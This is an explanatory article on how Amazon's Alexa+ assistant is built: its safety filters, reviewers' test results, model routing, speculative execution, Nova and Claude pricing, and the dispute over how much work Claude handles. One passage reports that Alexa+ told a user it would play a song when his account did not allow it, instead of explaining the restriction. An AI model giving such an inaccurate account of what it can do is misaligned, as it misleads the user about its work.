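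Web navigation makes several of the earlier steps less certain. An API has defined parameters and normally reports whether a call succeeded, while a web page is designed for people, and its owner can move a button at any time. The system has to work out from the page which field is for the address and whether the booking succeeded. A mistake, such as booking the wrong day, could also cost money.

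There is little public evidence that this works. Amazon revised the article with the oven example in July 2026 but still wrote that Alexa+ "will be able to" do it. When Pogue asked for septic system repair, Alexa+ replied that it didn't support that service and offered a plumber. It seems to have been choosing from a fixed list of services rather than searching the web freely, although one request isn't enough to be sure.

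Most of the bookings that reviewers tested went through services officially connected to Alexa+. Wroclawski reserved a table through OpenTable without trouble. Even with these connections, some features arrived later than Amazon suggested. Amazon's February 2025 lunch example ended with a text message to a friend, but Pogue found in summer 2026 that Alexa+ couldn't send texts and heard that the feature was coming soon.

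### Filters around the model

Safety was the only area where Tran described no compromise. "We just didn't trust the models," he said. The engineers wrote safety instructions into the prompt and also added one set of filters, or guardrails, to check what goes into the model and another to check what comes out. If a child's question gets past the first set and the model writes something unsuitable, the second can still block the answer.

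Tran did not say what the filters detect or how often they make mistakes. Filters for harmful language would do little to prevent harmful actions, since a command to switch off a power strip can cause harm without containing any harmful language. To block that command, the system would need to know that an aquarium filter is plugged into the strip, which is a matter of context and of choosing the right device.

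### Reliable or amusing

Language models work with probabilities, so the same request can produce different results on different days. This variation is welcome in conversation but a nuisance when someone wants to turn on a light. Tangermann's *Amazon's New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess* quotes the objection that people want predictability when they control their homes and that language models aren't designed to provide it.

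As Tran's team made the system faster and more accurate, it became more robotic, so the engineers restored some of the variation in its responses. A request to turn on the lights should give the same result every time, but if a customer says "I'm bored", Alexa+ might offer music, return to an earlier conversation about holidays or reply, "Hi, bored. I'm Alexa." The system has to identify the kind of request before it can determine how much its response should vary, which creates another opportunity for error.

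Classic Alexa's jokes came from a team of comedy writers who built up a database of responses. Most of what Alexa+ says is unscripted. In *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, Rausch said that Amazon now shapes the personality through training data, further training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses. This explains part of what Amazon's 2025 account of the personality left out. Rausch was speaking about the models behind Alexa in general and didn't say whether Amazon does this with Claude.

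Customers can also choose among four styles: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Brief may appeal to people who find the assistant too talkative. Rausch told the New York Times columnist that early versions might answer a request for a 10-minute timer with a 500-word essay on the history of kitchen timers. Amazon reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026), a mostly favourable article, still listed overly chatty responses, delays and factual errors among users' complaints.

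### What testers and reviewers found

The complaint about the fish came from an internal channel where Amazon employees discuss unreleased features. Goldman reported in February 2026 that other testers there wrote that Alexa+ talked nonstop, ignored commands to be quiet or played music at full volume when nobody was home. According to Business Insider's *Alexa 'killed my fish'*, the channel had more than 6,400 members in October 2025, and dozens of them described routine tasks failing after they connected the new features to their homes. Some waited up to five minutes for a response.

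Amazon replied that the testers had used a different version from the public one and that the "overwhelming majority" of customer feedback was positive. The first point is fair, and a channel for reporting bugs will mostly collect problems. But reviewers of the public version found similar problems.

Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks in summer 2026, and it got about half of them right. Many came from Amazon's own list of things to try, so they were probably harder than most households' daily requests. Amazon said his experience was not typical and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. Alexa+ could also score this low even if each part of the system usually worked. If each task had four independent steps, and each step succeeded 84% of the time, Alexa+ would complete about 50% of the tasks.

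Wroclawski, who had used Alexa+ since October 2025, was much more positive. When he said it was damp in the bathroom, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan, and it understood "the light over the sink" without the light's official name. It also handled his five-year-old's pauses and repeated words well. He couldn't test a request like the one about Daisy, because searching camera footage requires a $20-a-month Ring plan he didn't have. But he asked Alexa+ to turn on his garden lights whenever a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, and it correctly created a rule for the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Like the Daisy request, this combines a camera, a condition and a time, but detecting any motion is easier than recognising a particular dog eating.

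Calendars worked well for both reviewers. Uber gave Wroclawski the wrong addresses but worked for Pogue some months later. Amazon may have fixed the fault by then, or Pogue may have been lucky.

The most awkward complaints for Amazon are about tasks that classic Alexa already did well. In August 2025, the New York Times columnist asked Alexa+ to cancel an alarm, as he had asked the old version hundreds of times. He got no response and went back to classic Alexa. Notebookcheck's reviewer set a timer while cooking, and Alexa+ later deleted it. Alexa+ listens for a few seconds after each answer so that people can continue without the wake word, and he thought it had picked up part of a conversation with his parents. In November 2026, a German reviewer who had mainly used Alexa for lights, timers, shopping lists and radio switched Alexa+ off after a week. He complained in mobiFlip's *Ich habe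 Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) that Amazon had made the assistant smarter but spoiled what used to work.

Rausch, however, said that customers who moved to Alexa+ listened to 25% more music, partly because they could explore an artist's work in conversation. This is compatible with the complaints, since average listening can rise while some people struggle to play a particular song. Amazon did not explain how it measured the increase.

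Users usually can't tell which step has failed. Pogue spent hours on his trouble with "Take Five" before he found that Alexa+ had registered his Spotify account as a free one, which does not allow requests for individual songs. The language model may have understood his request and selected the right expert, but it failed in its reply, where it said it would play the song instead of explaining the restriction. A better model might have given a more honest reply, but it could not have played the song without the right account. Pogue also could not tell from what he heard or saw whether the reply came from Nova, Claude or another model.

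## How a model is chosen for each request

Amazon has not published which versions of Nova and Claude it uses in Alexa+, or how it chooses between them for each request. Neither Daniel Rausch nor Anthropic's Mike Krieger would confirm the version of Claude when Amazon unveiled the assistant, according to VentureBeat's *Rebuilding Alexa*. Rausch added that he "cannot say for any given response" which model Alexa+ is using. He may have meant that the choice varies too much for him to know, or that he preferred not to say. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Lance Ulanoff asked Rausch how much of Alexa+ was Claude and suspected that he talked about picking the best model to avoid naming one.

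The engineers were more open at re:Invent, where they discussed which requests need a language model at all.

### Four requests

"Alexa, stop" is the simplest case, and Luu Tran called a language model "kind of overkill" for it. Earlier in the talk he used the same command to explain why his team wanted to reuse past processing, so a language model probably handled it at some stage. Tran didn't describe the replacement, but a small classifier that recognises a few fixed commands would probably be enough, because the rest of the software already tracks which song is playing or which alarm is ringing.

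A request like "turn on the lights" has to work every time and almost instantly. The engineers put information about the household's lights into the prompt for such requests, so a language model processed at least some of them, but they did not say which model. It could well be a small, fast one, since the wording is predictable and the answer is short. Amazon could also keep a conventional classifier for the standard phrase and use a language model only for remarks like "it looks dark in here", but the engineers did not confirm this in the talk.

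The third request comes from a parent who emailed Alexa+ a PDF of a child's school schedule and later asks when the homework is due. Tran said that a language model could answer, but the system would have to put the whole PDF into the prompt and work out when a question is about it. He seems to have said that a purpose-built model that isn't an LLM could do the job just as well. The automatic transcript in Kazuya's *Building and managing conversational AI at scale* has him saying that this "isn't" such a case, but that contradicts everything around it, so "isn't" is probably a mishearing of "is".

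A rough calculation shows why Tran cared about the tokens. If the schedule is 5,000 tokens long and Alexa+ includes it in each of a family's 20 daily requests, it adds 100,000 tokens a day. At $3 per million tokens, a typical list price for a mid-sized Claude model, the schedule alone would cost 30 cents a day, or $9 a month, which is nearly half the price of an Alexa+ subscription. Tran didn't explain what the smaller model does instead. It might identify which questions concern the schedule, or extract the dates when the email arrives so that the system only has to look them up.

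Planning a trip is the hardest of the four. In Amazon's demonstration video, a family asks for spring break ideas with a beach and nice weather, and Alexa+ suggests Santa Barbara, finds a restaurant and offers to book a catamaran tour. Sai Rupanagudi said that other systems often have trouble at the booking stage. The engineers again named no model, but Krieger's comments to VentureBeat suggest that the task requires one that can use many tools at once. He thought that Claude's 3.0 generation would have difficulty using so many.

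Alexa+ probably uses one of its more capable models to plan the trip, but it wouldn't need that model for the whole conversation. A smaller one could look up the weather or interpret "yes, please", in which case the family would be talking to several models without noticing.

### The models that are not language models

Language models have therefore replaced only part of the older system. Tran said his team trains many purpose-built models with SageMaker, the AWS product for building and training custom models. Some requests don't need a language model, and others may need one for only part of the work.

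In *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, Rausch said that over 70 "models" back Alexa and that Amazon trains them differently for different parts of the system. Chain Store Age described them as large language models, but Rausch didn't specify their type. If his total includes the small classifiers, the number of language models could be much lower.

### The candidates and their prices

The first generation of Nova ranged from the small, fast Micro through Lite to Pro, which Amazon presents as the best combination of accuracy, speed and cost. Among the Claude models, Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet is in the middle and Opus is larger.

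Amazon announced a second generation, Nova 2, in December 2025, two months before it opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. In Amazon's tests, Nova 2 Pro, then a preview, matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, and Nova 2 Lite matched or beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on most, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. A third model, Nova 2 Sonic, takes in and produces speech, so an assistant built on it could skip the separate transcription step. Amazon has not said that Alexa+ works this way.

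The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. Those for the first Nova models and Claude 3.5 come from Atonement Licensing, which recorded Bedrock's prices for the quarter when Alexa+ launched nationally. The March prices come from hikari-dev's *Comparing Anthropic API and AWS Bedrock Pricing* (2026). Maxim AI lists Claude Sonnet 5 on Bedrock, and the Opus 5 price is the same there as in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*.

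| Model | Input | Output | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | $0.035 | $0.14 | Early 2026 |
| Nova Lite | $0.06 | $0.24 | Early 2026 |
| Nova Pro | $0.80 | $3.20 | Early 2026 |
| Nova 2 Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | December 2025 |
| Nova 2 Pro (preview) | $1.25 | $10 | December 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 | $4 | Early 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | March 2026 |
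| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 | $25 | March 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | Later in 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | Later in 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | $1 | $3 | December 2026 |

A request with a 5,000-token prompt and a 50-token answer would cost about 0.02 cents with Nova Micro and about 1.6 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hundred million such requests would cost roughly $18,000 with Micro and $1.6 million with Sonnet. A small difference in how Alexa+ chooses between them could therefore greatly affect Amazon's costs.

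The price gap between Claude and Nova has narrowed. Claude 3.5 Haiku cost 13 times as much as Nova Lite for input and 17 times as much for output. Its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, costs only about 3 times as much as Nova 2 Lite for input and twice as much for output, mostly because Nova 2 Lite costs much more than Nova Lite did. Claude Sonnet 5 has the same output price as the Nova 2 Pro preview. If Amazon moved Alexa+ to newer versions of Nova, it may have gained accuracy but lost part of Nova's price advantage.

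List prices are also a poor guide to what a task costs, since models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent about $662 to run its benchmarks on Nova 2 Pro and $817 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If both had used the same tokens, Nova should have cost at most two thirds as much as Claude, or about $545. Nova presumably wrote longer answers or more reasoning. In a voice assistant, that extra output would add delay as well as cost.

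Amazon does not pay these list prices itself. It runs Nova on its own computers and buys Claude under a negotiated contract, which moves to charging by the token in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026). The list prices are useful mainly for comparing model sizes within a family and for seeing how the two families' prices have changed relative to each other.

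Amazon released its newest model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, and it costs $3 per million output tokens, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊云科技发布开放权重模型Amazon Ergo，每百万输出token定价3美元* (2026). *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Bedrock. That is nearly twice the speed Amazon gave for Nova Micro in 2024. Ergo's speed and price would suit a voice assistant. However, Amazon designed it for software engineering and for agents that carry out long tasks, and on Amazon's internal coding test it scored 65, against 85 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Amazon, 2026). The speed and coding results do not show how well Ergo would handle smart-home requests, such as choosing which lamp to turn on.

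### Starting before the answer is certain

Alexa+ does not always have to choose between a fast model and an accurate one. With speculative execution, which Tran described at re:Invent, it can use both:

1. The system sends the request to a fast model and an accurate model at the same time.
2. The fast model finishes first and predicts which expert and API to use.
3. The system begins to call that API without waiting for the accurate model.
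4. The accurate model finishes, and the system compares the two predictions.
5. If they agree, the system keeps the work it has already done. If they differ, it discards that work and follows the accurate model.

Tran said that the fast model was right in many cases because it was "close enough". He gave no figures, but an invented example shows how much time the method can save. Suppose the fast model takes 0.3 seconds, the accurate model takes 1.0 second, the action takes 0.5 seconds, and the two models agree 90% of the time.

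If the system waits for the accurate model, every request takes 1.5 seconds. If it speculates and the fast model is right, the action is done after 0.8 seconds, and the accurate model confirms it at 1.0 second. If the fast model is wrong, the system restarts the action at 1.0 second and finishes at 1.5 seconds. The average is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05 seconds, 30% less than waiting every time.

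A faster first model would not help in this example. The first model could take up to 0.5 seconds without delaying anything, because the system waits for confirmation at 1.0 second. Amazon would do better to use the spare 0.2 seconds for a slightly larger model that is right more often, since each extra percentage point of agreement saves 5 milliseconds on average.

Speculation saves time but not money, because both models run for every request and the accurate one costs as much as it would alone. With Nova Micro as the fast model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the accurate one, speculation would add about 1% to the list-price bill. Tran didn't say which models his team paired, and both could have come from the same family, such as Haiku and Sonnet.

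### Which actions can start early

If the fast model is wrong in 10% of cases, the system will start the wrong action in those cases. Tran said the APIs therefore have to be "idempotent", free of unintended side effects, or otherwise safe to call or undo. An idempotent operation has the same result whether the system performs it once or many times. Setting a lamp to "on" is idempotent, but toggling it is not, because a second toggle reverses the first.

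Idempotence only makes it safe to repeat the right action, so it doesn't help when the fast model chooses the wrong one. If the fast model picks the bedroom lamp and the accurate model picks the kitchen lamp, someone in the bedroom may wake up before the system corrects itself. Tran gave the wrong light as an example of what must not happen. Reversibility has a similar weakness, because some actions can cause harm before the system reverses them. A power strip is easy to switch back on, but an aquarium plugged into it may have gone without its filter in the meantime.

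The safest steps to start early are those that only retrieve information. For a restaurant booking, the system could look up free tables based on the fast model's prediction, then wait for the accurate model before reserving one. For music, it could find the song and load the first few seconds without playing them. It should always wait for the accurate model before sending a text message, because a message can't be taken back once someone has read it.

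This limits the benefit where speed matters most. When asked to turn on a light, Alexa+ can find the lamp and check that it is connected ahead of time, but if it has to wait for the accurate model before sending the command, the customer still waits for that model. A fast model that is accurate enough to act alone would be better for lights than speculation.

### A classifier, a cascade or parallel calls

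Researchers call the general problem routing. One solution is a small classifier that estimates how difficult each request is and sends it to only one model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) calls this prescriptive routing and explains that an operator can adjust the classifier's threshold to set the balance between cost and performance.

In a cascade, the cheaper model answers first, and the system calls the more expensive one only if a check finds that answer inadequate. The system has more information than the classifier did, because an answer can reveal a difficulty that wasn't apparent from the question. But hard requests take longer, since the two models run one after the other.

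The third design calls several models in parallel. In a version Tran described, the system calls all of them and then takes the fastest, most accurate or cheapest answer. He noted that this uses up computing capacity, and said his team had found that it needed a combination of techniques. Speculative execution is also a parallel design, but the system begins to act before it has all the answers.

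The comparison of designs below uses the same invented numbers. It assumes that the classifier and the cascade never make a mistake and add no time of their own.

| Design | Average time | Fast-model calls per 100 requests | Accurate-model calls per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait for the accurate model | 1.50 s | 0 | 100 |
| Speculative execution | 1.05 s | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 0.90 s | 100 | 10 |
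| Perfect classifier | 0.87 s | 90 | 10 |

No real classifier is perfect, so speculation may be a better choice than these assumptions suggest. If a classifier missed half of the difficult requests, 5 customers in 100 would get the wrong action, whereas speculation would always end with the accurate model's choice. A cautious classifier that sent 40 requests in 100 to the accurate model would average 1.08 seconds, slightly slower than speculation, but would still avoid 60% of the calls to that more expensive model. A company that cares most about delay might therefore prefer speculation, but it would want a classifier or a cascade if cost mattered more.

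### How to weigh quality, cost and delay

All of these designs approximate the same rule. For each request, the system should pick the model with the highest score:

score = expected quality − (a × cost) − (b × delay)

The weights *a* and *b* set how much quality the operator will give up to save a cent or a second. Suppose quality is the percentage chance of getting the request right, and the operator will give up one point to save a cent and five to save a second. A small model takes 0.3 seconds and a large one 1.0 second, and they cost the same as Nova Micro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for the 5,000-token prompt.

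If the small model is 97% likely to turn on the right lights and the large one 98%, the small model scores 95.5 and the large one 91.4, so the system should use the small model. If the small model would plan a trip well 60% of the time and the large one 85%, the scores are 58.5 and 78.4, so the system should use the large model. With these weights, the system should use the large model whenever its expected success rate is more than about 5.1 percentage points higher.

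That threshold depends on prices. If the large model were Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10, the threshold would fall to about 4.5 points, and some requests should move to Claude even though neither model's quality had changed. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) makes this point about routers with a fixed cutoff, which operators have to reset whenever the price gap changes.

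The harder problem is predicting how good a model's answer will be. *IPR* (2025), a paper about the router that Amazon sells on Bedrock, describes small models that predict how well each of several language models would respond to a given prompt. These small models were trained on 1.5 million prompts with quality scores for responses from 11 language models. The user sets a tolerance between 0 and 1 for how much predicted quality the router may give up for a lower price. To add another language model, engineers train a small additional component and leave the main part of the router unchanged.

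The paper reports that the router cut costs by 43.9% while matching the quality of the strongest Claude model. If the router had chosen between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which costs almost four times as much, it would have needed to send about 60% of the work to Haiku to save that much. So most requests may not need the stronger model. But the 43.9% is relative to using the strongest model for everything, which Alexa+ has not done since its unveiling, so Amazon could not expect to save another 43.9% there. Companies that sell routers have advertised far larger savings, up to 98% in one case that *Rerouting LLM Routers* mentions.

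*LLMRank* (2025) introduces a router that achieved 89.2% of the best balance of quality and cost possible with full knowledge of every model's answer, as measured on a standard benchmark. But it also reports a weakness in many existing routers, which learn to send most requests to a single model.

*RouterWorld* (2026), which cites Amazon's account of the Alexa rebuild, found the same tendency in conversational systems that also take delay into account. This can happen when a router learns only from the model it picked, without data on how another would have done. For example, a router that stops sending children's questions to Claude gets no further evidence that Claude answered them better. *RouterWorld* warns that quality could fall for particular kinds of request or groups of users without the operator noticing. An average satisfaction score would hide this, since most customers would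 be as happy as before.

A router can also become outdated when new models are released. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* discusses RouteLLM, a router trained to choose between OpenAI's GPT-4 and a smaller model called Mixtral. RouteLLM also worked with new pairs of models without further training, but less well when the new models differed from each other on different kinds of request than the original pair. A router that had learned to send multi-step tasks to Claude could keep doing so after a new version of Nova became equally good at them, and Amazon would be paying extra for Claude without getting better results.

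These studies mostly measure the quality of written answers. Alexa+ can give a well-written answer and still turn on the wrong lamp, so a router that does well on research benchmarks might do worse in a home.

### What fits Amazon's description

If Bedrock's ready-made router works as AWS documents it, Alexa+ cannot be relying on it alone. According to AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*, a customer must choose "exactly two models within the same family". The router can therefore choose between Nova Lite and Nova Pro or between two Claude models, but not between Nova and Claude.

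The customer names one of the two models as the fallback and sets how much better the other's response must be. With Claude 3 Haiku as the fallback and a difference of 10%, the router switches to Claude 3 Sonnet only if it predicts that Sonnet's response will be at least 10% better. AWS has optimised the router only for English and says the router can't adjust to performance data from a particular application. For instance, it couldn't take into account that Alexa users often repeat a request because the wrong lamp came on. The Alexa team might use this router within a model family or have a more flexible version of its own, but it needs something else to choose between Nova and Claude.

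Amazon's February 2025 technical post described a routing system that matches each request with the best model "instantly". This sounds most like a classifier that runs before the model is called. The re:Invent talk also described speculative execution, which implies some parallel calls. Amazon has not described a cascade, although Tran's "combination of techniques" could include one.

Much of what Amazon has said also fits a simpler design, in which engineers decide in advance which model each part of the system uses. They could assign a small Nova model to choose the expert, for example, and a Claude model to plan trips. Rausch spoke of models "that we choose for different tasks", which may refer to choices that people made during development. Brittany Hurst recommended picking models of the right size for specific use cases. With fixed assignments, the choice would depend on the type of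 task, not on the wording of each request, so Alexa+ could choose a model without predicting the quality of any answer.

Alexa+ most plausibly uses fixed assignments for many steps, a classifier for some requests and speculation where delay matters most. This is an inference from general descriptions, and Amazon may have changed the design since.

NBC Miami quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying that Alexa+ is "always using the best model for each task". Tran listed processor costs and capacity among the things his team had to consider, along with accuracy, speed and personality, so the "best" model need not be the most accurate. Under a rule like the one above, the best model for turning on a light can be the less accurate one, or could even be one that happens to have free capacity on a busy evening. Outsiders can't check the claim because Amazon hasn't published the weight it gives each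 factor, and changing those weights would redistribute the work among the models without making the claim untrue.

### What "model-agnostic" means

In February 2025, Rausch called Alexa+ "model-agnostic" and told VentureBeat that it would "continue to evolve with the best models available anywhere on Bedrock". But when TechRadar asked about Claude, he suggested that Amazon does have a preference, replying that Nova models were "definitely where we start" and praising their price, speed and accuracy.

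Tran said the early models were too weak to do everything, so his team built the system to switch among several during development. The engineers then realised they could leave the switching on in the live product. Bedrock lets them replace the underlying model while the system is running, without updating anyone's Echo.

Bedrock identifies each model by a short name such as "amazon.nova-lite-v1:0", and a program can switch models from one request to the next by changing that name. This would let Amazon try a new model on a small share of requests or move traffic to another model during an outage, though Tran didn't discuss either use.

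Getting equally good results from the new model takes much more work, starting with the prompts. Tran said that engineers have to try what works and what doesn't, "especially with different models". A prompt worded and trimmed for the current Nova model may make a Claude model slower or less accurate.

Until Amazon has tuned a new model to sound like Alexa, customers might also hear the assistant's personality change halfway through a conversation, becoming more formal or more talkative. The engineers would also have to test all the steps together, because a replacement that is more accurate on average may still fail on a few requests that the old model handled. Customers will notice if their morning alarm doesn't go off.

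Fine-tuned models are the hardest to replace. When Amazon replaces a model it has trained on Alexa's requests, it can reuse the training data but has to repeat the training and testing. A more capable model could do worse at first if the old one had learned details such as the words people use for their lamps.

Customisation probably favours Nova over Claude. Amazon (2025) introduced Nova Forge, a service that lets companies add their own data at an early stage of a Nova model's training, and Amazon's own teams presumably have at least as much access. AWS also charges the same for running a customised Nova model as for the standard one, according to its *Amazon Bedrock* price list. A small Nova model trained on Alexa's requests could therefore become accurate enough to replace a larger general model without costing more to run. Once Amazon had invested in such a model, though, switching to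 another would take more than changing the model's name in the software.

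## The dispute over how much of Alexa+ runs on Claude

Two days after Amazon unveiled Alexa+, the business news channel CNBC reported that Claude was handling most of the assistant's work. Amazon called this false and said that Nova was handling most of it. A year later both accounts were still circulating, and neither side had published data to support its own. The accounts are based on different measures, so they conflict less than the word "false" suggests.

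NBC Miami's *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI* (2025) carries the CNBC report of 28 February 2025, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Claude was handling the "vast majority" of the questions customers had been asking the new Alexa. They also said Claude had handled the more complex tasks at the launch event, where Amazon showed Alexa+ reserving a table, ordering groceries and booking an Uber. One of them said Claude handled the queries that needed "intellectual heft". Amazon still used its own models for tasks that required less reasoning.

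These claims are hard to reconcile. Most of what people ask a voice assistant is simple, so if Amazon's models took the simple requests, Claude is unlikely to have handled the vast majority of all questions, unless the people using Alexa+ at that point mostly asked hard ones. CNBC's summary at the top of the article makes only the narrower claim that Claude was powering the majority of complex tasks.

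### What Amazon denied

Anthropic declined to comment. An Amazon spokesperson said the information in the story was false and wrote in an email that "over the past four weeks Nova handled over 70% of conversations", and that these included complex requests. The spokesperson added that the split doesn't matter to customers because both models are excellent.

Amazon's reply is specific only about Nova's share of conversations. CNBC's story also included claims about the demonstrations, Claude's use in Amazon's product search and advertising, and a deal for free Claude capacity that had run out. Amazon didn't say which of these it considered false. PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities* took the denial to cover the most advanced features. The sentence it quotes from Amazon doesn't go that far, because Nova could have handled some complex requests, as Amazon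 said, while Claude handled most of them.

Amazon's four weeks also ended before the public could use Alexa+, since early access began in March. The "customers" in CNBC's report and the people behind the "conversations" in Amazon's reply must therefore have been employees, invited testers or a similar group. Neither Amazon nor CNBC described these people or said how many there were. Testers often try difficult requests on purpose and may make fewer simple ones, such as setting timers, than ordinary households, so a percentage from February 2025 is weak evidence of the percentage once millions of people had the assistant.

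VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Monday of launch week. If Amazon had switched to the new model for the launch, its four-week figure would mostly describe the system before the switch.

### What people said afterwards

Anthropic's Mike Krieger seems to have contradicted Amazon's emphasis in the same week. A short summary of VentureBeat's launch article quotes him describing the new Alexa as "biased more toward [Anthropic's] technology". A much longer copy of the article doesn't contain the quotation, so VentureBeat may have cut it from a later version, or the summary may have taken it out of a sentence that meant something slightly different. Even if the wording is right, Krieger could have meant that Claude took more requests, that it took the more important ones, or that engineers had designed the system around what Claude could do. Rausch's remark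 to TechRadar that Amazon starts with Nova suggests the opposite, but is just as hard to quantify.

In a March interview for The Verge's *Anthropic’s plan to win the AI race*, Krieger said the project with Amazon came up in his third week at Anthropic, and that he wrote a simple prototype to see what talking to an Alexa-like system with a Claude model would be like. He said Anthropic compressed about a year of work on speed into three to six months because delay matters so much in a voice assistant. He declined to discuss the economics of the deal.

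This suggests that Anthropic expected Claude to answer people who were waiting for a reply, not only to do slow background jobs. A company would be unlikely to rush a year of optimisation for a model that Alexa+ seldom called, but it might do so for one that handled a quarter of conversations, if those were the ones Amazon planned to show on stage. Krieger described Anthropic's contribution as its most advanced models and knowing how to make them work for "really complex use cases", which fits CNBC's narrower claim better than its broader one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CPO*, which covers the same talk, calls Claude one of several models behind the new Alexa.

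The Wall Street Journal covered the question again on 27 February 2026, just over three weeks after Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. It reported that Anthropic's models handle the most technical requests. Amazon again put Nova's share above 70%.

The repeated figure is hard to interpret because "above 70%" could mean 71% or 95%. The mix may have barely changed during the year Alexa+ went from a test group to the general public, or Amazon may have kept using a number it was comfortable with. Documents from late 2025 and early 2026, which TechNews described in July, show that Amazon was by then moving requests from Claude to its own models, so Nova's share has probably risen. Neither company appears to have published a newer figure.

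Some later reports that seem relevant to the dispute concern a different product. In June 2026, The Next Web listed Alexa in a subtitle among the Amazon tools that "rely heavily on Claude", but the article names Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store. Claude's role in that assistant is not evidence of what share of Echo requests it handles.

### Six ways to measure a share

Amazon counted conversations, while CNBC's sources referred to questions and complex tasks. Claude's share of Alexa+ could also be measured in model calls, tokens or money, and each measure would give a different percentage for the same month of use.

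A conversation can contain one question or many, and Amazon hasn't said how it decides where a conversation ends or how it classifies one that used both models. Such mixed conversations must be fairly common if Alexa+ picks a model for each request, as Amazon described. For example, someone planning a weekend away might get the weather from Nova and an itinerary from Claude. Amazon could count that conversation under the model that answered first, the one that answered most often, or both.

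Counting questions avoids having to decide where a conversation ends, but a single question can still involve several model calls. If Nova always selected the expert, it would be used for every question that needed a language model, including those where Claude contributed most to the answer.

Tokens are closer to the amount of computing each model does, and money reflects what Amazon has at stake. People who ask whether Alexa+ "really" runs on Claude probably mostly want to know which model handles the difficult requests, but difficulty is the least well defined measure. Booking a table takes several steps but little thought, while a riddle takes thought but no API calls. CNBC's "complex tasks" and Amazon's "complex requests" may not be the same set.

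### One hundred conversations

Claude's share of Alexa+ conversations can be much larger among hard conversations than overall. Suppose people have 100 conversations with Alexa+, of which 25 are hard. If Claude handles 28 of the 100, including 20 of the hard ones, and Nova handles the rest, Claude's share is 28% of all conversations but 80% of the hard ones.

| | Nova | Claude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
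| Easy conversations | 67 | 8 | 75 |
| Hard conversations | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| All conversations | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Amazon could say that Nova handled over 70% of conversations, including complex requests, and CNBC's sources could say that Claude handled most of the complex tasks, since it took 80% of the hard conversations. Both statements would be true in this example, without stretching the meaning of any word.

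It also doesn't depend on exactly 25 conversations being hard. If Nova handled more than 70 of the 100 conversations, Claude handled fewer than 30, and 30 is more than half of any number below 60. So Claude could have handled most of the hard conversations as long as fewer than 60 were hard. That would be true in almost any home, where people mostly ask for music, timers and lights, but it might not be true for testers who were trying to break the system.

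Calculating the other measures in the example requires a few more assumptions. An easy conversation has one question and takes two model calls, each with 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens. A hard conversation has three questions and takes nine calls, each with 5,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. The example also assumes that Amazon pays the early 2026 list prices for Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

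| What is counted | Nova's share | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 72% | 28% |
| Questions | 55% | 45% |
| Model calls | 48% | 52% |
| Tokens | 34% | 66% |
| Hard conversations | 20% | 80% |
| Cost at list prices | 12% | 88% |

Claude's share ranges from 28% to 88% for the same 100 conversations. If Amazon replaced Nova Pro with the cheaper Nova Lite, Claude would account for 99% of the cost. This helps explain why Amazon would work to move requests away from Claude while telling reporters that Nova already handled most conversations.

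The cost figures are the least realistic, because Amazon doesn't pay list prices. One of CNBC's sources said Amazon had free capacity, and while that lasted, Claude's share of the bill for Alexa+ could have been close to zero.

### The claim about all questions

The statement that Claude answered the vast majority of all questions is much harder to reconcile with Amazon's figure. Conversations with Claude may have been longer, but in the example they already contain about twice as many questions on average as conversations with Nova, and Claude still answers less than half of all questions. Claude would reach 80% only if its conversations contained about ten times as many questions as Nova's. Planning a holiday may take ten times as many questions as turning on a lamp, but the averages are unlikely to differ by that much.

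A difference in timing is more plausible. CNBC's sources gave no dates, and Amazon's figure covered only the previous four weeks. If Claude handled 90% of questions each month from September 2024 to January 2025, and Amazon then moved most of the work to Nova, leaving Claude with 28% in February, Claude's average over the six months would be about 80%, assuming the same number of questions each month. Someone who had worked on the project since the autumn could then say in good faith that Claude handled the vast majority of questions, while Amazon could truthfully say that Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the past four weeks.

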